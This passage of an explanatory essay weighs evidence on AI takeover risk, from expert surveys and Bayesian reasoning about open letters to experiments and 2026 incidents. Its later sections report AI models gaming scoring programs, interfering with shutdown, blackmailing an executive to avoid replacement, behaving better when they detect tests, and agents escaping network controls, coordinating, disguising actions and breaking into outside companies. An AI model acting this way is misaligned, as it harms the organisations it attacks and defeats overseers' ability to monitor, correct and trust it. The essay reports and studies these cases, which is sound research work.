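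The specialists are also self-selected, since someone who thinks extinction from AI is absurd is unlikely to spend ten years studying it. Garfinkel mentions this as a reason why even the average estimate among people who have thought hard about AI risk may be too high.

Broad surveys of AI researchers partly avoid this problem. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Other respondents, asked about the same outcome resulting from a failure to control AI, gave a median of 10%. Failure to control AI is only one way that outcome could happen, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. The survey is good evidence that the worry extends well beyond campaigners, but this inconsistency makes its specific percentages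 unreliable.

In 2025 Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that over three-quarters agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to gain power and avoid being switched off. The experts who worried least tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. The survey can't establish whether learning the arguments makes people worry or whether worried people are more likely to read them. It does show that many experts accept or reject warnings without knowing one of the main arguments for them.

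In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing results from a standing panel of more than 300 specialists. It regularly asks them for dated forecasts about what AI will do and how it will affect the economy. This is a good way to build the track record that most people who warn about AI lack, though it will be a record of forecasting AI progress rather than catastrophe.

### Who gains from a warning, and who from denying it

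Goldman gives an example of how interests affect experts. Among studies of new cancer drugs, 38% of those sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have picked better drugs to study, but the gap is still a good reason to discount their praise. An unfavourable study sponsored by a company would deserve more attention than usual, because such studies are rare.

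It is unclear whether an AI company's warning goes against its interests or serves them. A chief executive who says that the company's product might kill everyone seems to be speaking against the company's interests. Sceptics reply that the warning is an advertisement, because a machine that could end the world must be powerful and so worth investing in. The warning might also encourage rules that only large companies can afford to follow. The money at stake is enough to cloud anyone's judgment. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads its institute on AI's effects on society, was worth an estimated $21.3 billion in November 2026.

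Critics also point out that the leaders keep building advanced AI. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die* asks why many of them are going "full speed ahead" so soon after signing the March 2023 letter that called for a pause. Elon Musk did sign that letter, and he started the AI company xAI the same year. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed only the later statement on extinction, which didn't call for a pause. They may also believe that if they stopped, somebody less careful would build advanced AI first. That belief is convenient for them, but it means that continuing to build isn't proof that they are insincere.

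According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, company heads used to speak openly about building superintelligence and then became quieter, although their research had changed little. If the warnings were mainly advertising, we might expect them to continue for as long as companies need investors. Advertising can explain the change only if the talk had begun to hurt the companies more than it helped them, for instance by attracting regulators.

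Warning of catastrophe may now be even riskier for AI executives. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. They cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. Whatever the court decides, a chief executive who warns of extinction now gives material to people who want to shut down the company. Future warnings from executives should therefore count for slightly more than past ones, and their silence should be less reassuring, because lawyers may have advised it.

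People who deny the danger also have interests, usually larger ones. Investors and developers have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI and would lose a great deal if governments halted its development. Ethics Unwrapped also cites sunk costs and the fear of missing out, which can distort the judgment of people who sincerely believe they are objective. Kehoe may well have believed what he said for forty years about lead in petrol, while the industry paid for his laboratory.

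Campaigners and authors have much less money at stake, but they aren't neutral. Yudkowsky and Soares sell a book about the end of the world, and their institute depends on donors who fear it. More importantly, they have spent much of their working lives on this problem, and it would be very painful to conclude that it was never serious. Asterisk's reviewer complains that both are "persistently unable to update their priors", meaning that new evidence doesn't change their minds. Yudkowsky did once make a major change of mind, when he gave up trying to build superintelligence as fast as possible. But that was long before today's AI systems existed, so it doesn't answer the complaint about how he has treated the evidence since.

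A few people have left jobs or risked money to give their warnings, which is hard to explain as advertising. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later let former employees keep their shares.

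But a sacrifice is evidence of sincerity, and sincere people are often wrong. In 2011 some followers of the radio preacher Harold Camping spent their savings on advertisements saying that Judgment Day would fall on 21 May. Kokotajlo was far better informed than they were because he had worked inside a leading AI company, but most of his colleagues had similar information and stayed. If his leaving is evidence of danger, their staying is some evidence against it. Each colleague's decision to stay is weaker evidence than his decision to leave, because people have many reasons to keep a well-paid job, but many more people stayed.

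Readers should discount what people say when they have an interest in the matter, but shouldn't treat it as false. By this standard, the testimony of both executives who warn and investors who deny counts for little. Readers should discount least the opinions of people with relevant knowledge and little to gain either way, such as academics who built their reputations before the question of extinction came up.

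### What a thousand signatures are worth

Goldman also explains why it can be a mistake to count heads. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Once you know what the guru thinks, you learn nothing more from the followers, however many there are, because they would agree whether the guru was right or wrong. For two people who hold the same belief, the calculation is:

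combined likelihood ratio = ratio for the first person × ratio for the second, given what the first believes

The second ratio is how much more likely the second person is to agree with the first when the belief is true than when it is false. If the second person blindly agrees with everything the first says, this ratio is 1. It is also 1 if they agree 80% of the time whether or not the first person is right, since 80/80 is 1. The second person's agreement adds evidence only if they are more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

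Suppose a scientist would sign a warning about AI with a probability of 60% if the danger is serious and 30% if it isn't. That signature has a likelihood ratio of 2. Now suppose that other people sign too, and that the reader started with a 10% belief in the danger:

| Who signs | Combined likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One scientist | 2 | 18% |
| Ten scientists who each reached the conclusion independently | 1,024 | 99% |
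| One scientist and 999 people who simply found the scientist's argument persuasive | 2 | 18% |
| The same thousand, except that ten of the 999 had tested the argument | 12 | 58% |
| The same again, but ten others also tested it and refused to sign | 1.3 | 13% |

In the last two rows, a person who has tested the argument has a 60% chance of signing if the danger is serious and a 50% chance if it isn't. Each signature multiplies the odds that the danger is serious by only 1.2, but ten multiply them by about 6. Each refusal multiplies them by 40/50, or 0.8. The numbers are invented, but they show that ten careful people can matter more than 990 others, and that a reader needs to know how many careful people refused.

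An open letter, such as the 2023 statement on extinction, lists the people who signed it but never how many read it and declined. A survey with a few hundred answers can therefore be more informative than a petition with 71,000 names, provided that the researchers chose whom to ask without knowing their views and that most of those people replied.

Someone who relies on another person's argument isn't always like a guru's follower. Goldman accepts that a person who hears the reasons, looks hard for flaws and finds none has added evidence. Hinton and Bengio seem to have done something like this. Both had worked on neural networks for decades without campaigning about extinction, and both became much more worried as the systems improved. But Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them and knows the field equally well, thinks the fear of AI takeover is misguided. If all three count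 as having tested the argument, and each acceptance multiplies the odds by 1.2 and each rejection by 0.8, the combined factor is about 1.15, which would raise a belief of 10% only to about 11%.

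## What AI systems have shown so far

Experts disagree about AI takeover even after testing the arguments, so their opinions hardly change a reader's belief. The behaviour of AI systems can change it more, because the older warnings implied several predictions about what people should see long before any catastrophe. Experiments since 2025 and a series of break-ins in 2026 have now given some of these predictions a fair test.

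### What the two sides expected

The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in 1960 that if people can't easily interfere with a machine once it is running, they should be quite sure its purpose is the one they really want. This implies that machines will exploit the gap between what people ask for and what they mean. In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, argued that a machine cleverer than any person would design still better machines. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build a machine that clever in the twentieth century.

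In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to protect itself and gather resources. He warned that without special precautions, even a chess robot would resist being turned off, and that it "will try to break into other machines and make copies of itself". The philosopher Nick Bostrom added in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI with bad goals would behave well while it was weak, so that it would be released from testing.

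Sceptics expected something different. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that working out what people mean is part of intelligence, so a machine clever enough to run the world would not wreck it by misunderstanding an order. In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued that AI, unlike animals, has no survival instinct because it did not evolve. In a 2016 survey by Oren Etzioni, 92.5% of the 80 senior AI researchers who replied thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away or would never arrive.

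| Intermediate prediction | Source | What sceptics expected | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems exploit flaws in their objectives | Wiener, 1960 | Clever machines will know what people mean (Pinker, 2018) | Happened often, even when the system seemed to know what people meant |
| Systems resist shutdown | Omohundro, 2008 | No survival instinct (Zador and LeCun, 2019) | Happened in experiments, but depended heavily on the instructions |
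| Systems seek resources and break into other machines | Omohundro, 2008 | No drive to dominate (Zador and LeCun, 2019) | Happened during hacking tests |
| Systems copy themselves to escape control | Omohundro, 2008 | As above | Anthropic found no case in its 2026 incidents |
| Systems behave differently when tested | Bostrom, 2014 | No clear prediction | Happened in experiments |
| A dangerous system hides its goals until it can win | Bostrom, 2014 | Implausible without specific evidence (Barnett and colleagues, 2025) | Untested |
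| Systems become superhuman at nearly everything | Good, 1965, probably by 2000 | More than 25 years away, or never (2016 survey) | Good's date was wrong; systems are superhuman at some tasks and weak at others |

Researchers looked for many of these behaviours because the warnings had predicted them, so a single example is weak evidence. It matters more how easily the behaviour appears and whether it appears when nobody is trying to produce it.

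### Cheating for a higher score

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the system's attempts and makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend. For example, about ten years ago, an AI playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race.

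Leading models now cheat in more complicated ways. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that OpenAI's o3 model cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, where it could read the scoring program. It cheated in under 1% of its attempts at a larger set of software tasks. When METR's staff asked o3 ten times whether its cheating was what the user had wanted, it answered no each time.

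OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a retrospective review of a training run for an unreleased research model. The review found that attempts to search for hidden files or scoring programs became more common as training went on, and that the training then reinforced this behaviour. Impossible tasks also seem to encourage it. In one test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models had never correctly solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another while cheating.

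This is the clearest success for the older warnings, and it is a problem for Pinker's argument. He was right that clever systems would understand what people mean. One of OpenAI's agents wrote that what it was doing was "arguably unauthorized" and then weighed that against the goal of finding a solution. Wiener's worry required only that a machine pursue the purpose people had actually built into it, which it could do without misunderstanding anybody.

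### Experiments on shutdown and deception

Palisade Research, another nonprofit, gave models easy maths problems in 2025 and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next one. In 79 of 100 runs, o3 interfered with the shutdown and carried on. When Palisade instructed it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100 runs.

Two researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were ambiguous, since the models had orders both to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown. When they told the models that shutting down took priority, the interference stopped. Palisade then tested more models with firmer instructions. Some still interfered, up to 97% of the time in certain conditions.

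These results fit Omohundro's argument quite well. He expected machines to resist shutdown because they can't finish a job when they are off, which doesn't require a survival instinct. The results don't look much like such an instinct, since a model that wanted to live would not usually stop resisting because someone had clarified which order took priority. They also suggest that clearer orders can prevent much of the resistance.

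In an experiment the same year, Anthropic's researchers gave 16 models access to the email of an invented company. Each model could read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%.

Sceptics call the blackmail experiment contrived, and it was. The researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, and the secret affair and deadline in the scenario strongly suggested blackmail. A model trained on thousands of thrillers might simply have been continuing the story as a thriller would.

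One result doesn't fit well with the explanation that Claude was playing a part. In a version where Claude first considered whether the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it concluded it was being tested. If Claude had been playing a part, we might expect more blackmail when it thought the scene was invented. The comparison is imperfect because Claude reached these conclusions itself, and whatever led it to suspect a test might also have made it more cautious.

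The gap between 55% and 6.5% also makes good test results harder to trust. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI, reported that a new kind of training had cut o3's rate of covert rule-breaking from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, and the researchers could not rule out that this explained part of the fall.

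Testers have begun to measure both how models behave and whether they can tell when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave four models the role of research assistants inside a leading AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, also examined how well the models could tell a test from real use, which matters because good behaviour is much better evidence when a model can't tell the difference.

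### The agents that broke into other companies

The most serious evidence came from tests that went wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack software. It ran them as agents, AI systems that carry out a task by taking many actions on their own. OpenAI reports that the agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Although no human had told them to, they broke into parts of the company's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own programs on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

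OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, found that about 1,200 of them had been exchanging messages and that about 700 had worked together on the attack. The agents were trying to get better scores. Most had already got an answer to their task by cheating, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had found it, so they looked for ways to fool the program. In about 7% of the transcripts, they had disguised some of their own actions. OpenAI's version of the scoring program made no such check, so these efforts did not improve their scores.

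Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering access and information that might be useful to the group. This is very close to what Omohundro predicted in 2008, including breaking into other machines.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs, across three incidents, in which a Claude model broke into outside organisations' real systems. The model had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but Anthropic and a contractor had left the connection open by mistake.

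The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that everything was staged, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. After trying to get money for something it needed, it released harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. The newest model, an internal research version, stopped when it realised that it had broken into a real company.

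Anthropic considers this more an operational failure than a failure of the models' goals, and found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. It has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the false instructions make it quite plausible. Its suggestion that newer models behave better has much less support. The newest model stopped in its only run, but a model that stops only half the time would have an even chance of doing the same. At OpenAI, the agents mainly responsible ran on a new research model.

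The rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is less reassuring than it sounds because most of those runs probably never gave Claude a real target to attack. Among the six that did, Claude stopped in only one. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusion, so other cases may well have gone unnoticed too. Axios reports that Meta's models also hacked real systems during testing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gives METR's count of 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. Nobody has a reliable figure for how many opportunities AI systems had to do such things.

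These were hacking tests with many of the usual safeguards removed, and the companies had asked the agents to attack something. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary office assistant would break into another company. An important difference from the blackmail experiment is that nobody designed these tests to produce this behaviour.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

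### Ordinary faults that developers can fix

Barnett and colleagues argued in November 2025 that the known faults of AI systems are human-like, rare and fixable. They say engineers made cars and planes safe by releasing successive versions and correcting whatever went wrong, and that OpenAI made GPT-5 far easier to control than GPT-1 in the same way. They think the most plausible future risks have precedents in current systems, such as flattery and reward hacking.

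Barnett and colleagues also reject Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison between AI training and evolution, concluding that "you do get what you train for". Evolution favoured ancestors who reproduced, yet it produced people who enjoy ice cream, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce equally unpredictable desires. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can alter only the genome, which contains nothing a person learns during life, while training directly adjusts all the connections in a neural network. They consider training more like bringing up a child, who will very probably condemn lending money at interest after growing up where everyone condemns it.

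This is a good objection to the comparison with evolution, which was never close. The events of 2026 support the objection, but awkwardly. OpenAI's training rewarded complicated cheating and produced agents that cheated that way, so the company got the high score it trained for but not what it wanted.

The agents' faults were human-like. They divided up the work and followed one another's orders. When one paused because it thought its next step would be wrong, another set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. But human-like motives are reassuring only if we would trust people with the same abilities, and few employers would continue to employ 700 staff who had broken into another company to cheat in an exam.

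Yudkowsky and Soares reply more generally that fixing weak systems doesn't show the fixes will hold for strong ones. Before an AI can defeat people, it has little to gain by rebelling, so its obedience doesn't show what it would do if it could win. Engineers can test their methods only before that point, but the methods have to work after it, on the first attempt.

Barnett and colleagues answer that there is no sharp line between "before" and "after". Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They expect AI systems to spend time in that middle range, where people can see problems and correct them. So far this looks right. The July agents could do real damage but weren't powerful enough to succeed, and afterwards OpenAI isolated the model, delayed some training and increased its monitoring.

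People also have to notice problems before they can correct them. In late May, one team at OpenAI saw agents using the internet without permission, but the people who dealt with a related fault in early July did not know what it meant. They repaired the system and restarted the tests, and the agents were communicating again within days. The middle range gives people a chance to learn, and it is more valuable the longer it lasts.

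### How fast ability is growing

METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. On METR's largely software-based tasks, the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, which would increase it tenfold every year.

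The exact figure is much less certain than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in those estimates could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. If that applied to the new tasks, the 27-hour horizon might really be 12 or 62 hours. At the current pace, an error of that size would change the date at which models reach any given horizon by only about four months.

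Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem in data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some earlier progress look less impressive, but it hardly affects the progress since March 2025, because the best models had already passed that range by then.

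None of this amounts to the broad superhuman ability that Good expected. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgement from the same update. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, but it may take months to find out whether a research idea is good.

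Good's other prediction, that AI would speed up the improvement of AI, has partly come true. METR's assessment of Anthropic, summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. But outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A doubling of speed is also a long way from an intelligence explosion, which would need each improvement to bring the next one sooner.

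### Predictions that failed

People who worry about AI have sometimes expected progress too soon. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he had thought it plausible that models would reach a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached a little over two hours. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, had models scoring 85% on a standard coding test by the end of August 2025. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the best score was 75%.

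Those misses look less important now than they did at the time. By November 2026, Mowshowitz judged that AI's effect on research was several months ahead of the same scenario. In January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. A new model reached about 12 hours within weeks, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her software forecasts much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original prediction, though METR had changed the tasks in between.

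The older warnings also did not predict some things that mattered more than dates, including language models that usually understand what people want. Yudkowsky and Soares doubted that weaker systems would give a clear sign of danger, yet OpenAI itself called the July break-ins a "warning shot". The break-ins suggest that people may get more notice than Yudkowsky and Soares expected, provided that later systems don't hide better, but they don't refute the claim that a superintelligence would give no clear sign.

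Sceptics have done worse at predicting AI's abilities. LeCun said in January 2022 that no model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly by 2023. In March 2022, the psychologist Gary Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. The researchers who predicted in 2016 that superintelligence was more than 25 years away can't be proved right before 2041, but far fewer of them would probably give that answer today.

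### How far this should move belief

Consider a reader comparing two views. On the first, people will probably lose control if developers build much more capable AI by present methods. On the second, they will probably keep it. These are rough guesses at how likely each finding was by the end of 2026 on either view:

| Finding | If people will probably lose control | If they will probably keep it | Likelihood ratio |
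|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models often cheat for higher scores | 95% | 80% | 1.2 |
| Models resist shutdown or blackmail people in experiments | 80% | 60% | 1.3 |
| Models behave better when they recognise a test | 85% | 65% | 1.3 |
| Agents work together to hack outside companies without orders | 50% | 25% | 2.0 |
| Everyday systems mostly do as people ask, and have become easier to control | 60% | 90% | 0.67 |

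Cheating has a low ratio because many engineers who expect no catastrophe also expected AI systems to cheat. The break-ins have the highest ratio because almost no optimists predicted them. Even so, people could test a hacking model carelessly and still learn to control AI later.

Multiplying all five ratios gives about 2.8, which would raise a belief of 10% to 23%. That increase is probably too large, because the first four findings may all result from training that rewards a high score however the system gets it. A reader who counted only the break-ins and the good everyday behaviour would multiply the odds by 1.3 and reach 13%. Someone who thinks the break-ins were equally likely on both views would end up between 7% and 13%. Careful readers can disagree about whether the evidence so far has raised or lowered the risk, but it is hard to get from 10% to near-certainty with reasonable numbers.

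The table leaves out METR's time horizons because they are evidence that very capable AI is coming, which both views already assume. The overall risk is the 13% or 23% above multiplied by the chance that such AI arrives. If that chance is 80% by 2040, the overall risk is about 10% or 18%.

Misuse is a separate risk. OpenAI expects many other models, including ones that anybody can download, to match its agents' abilities soon. A criminal could use such an agent to attack a hospital even if the agent's goals weren't flawed. Making AI more obedient reduces the risk of takeover, but it also makes AI more useful to criminals.
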